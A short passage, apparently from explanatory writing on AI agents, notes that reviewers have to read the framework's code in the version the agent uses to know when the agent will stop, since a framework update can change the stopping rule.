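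To know when an agent will stop, a reviewer also has to read the framework's code, in the version the agent uses. A framework update can change the stopping rule without changing the project's own files.
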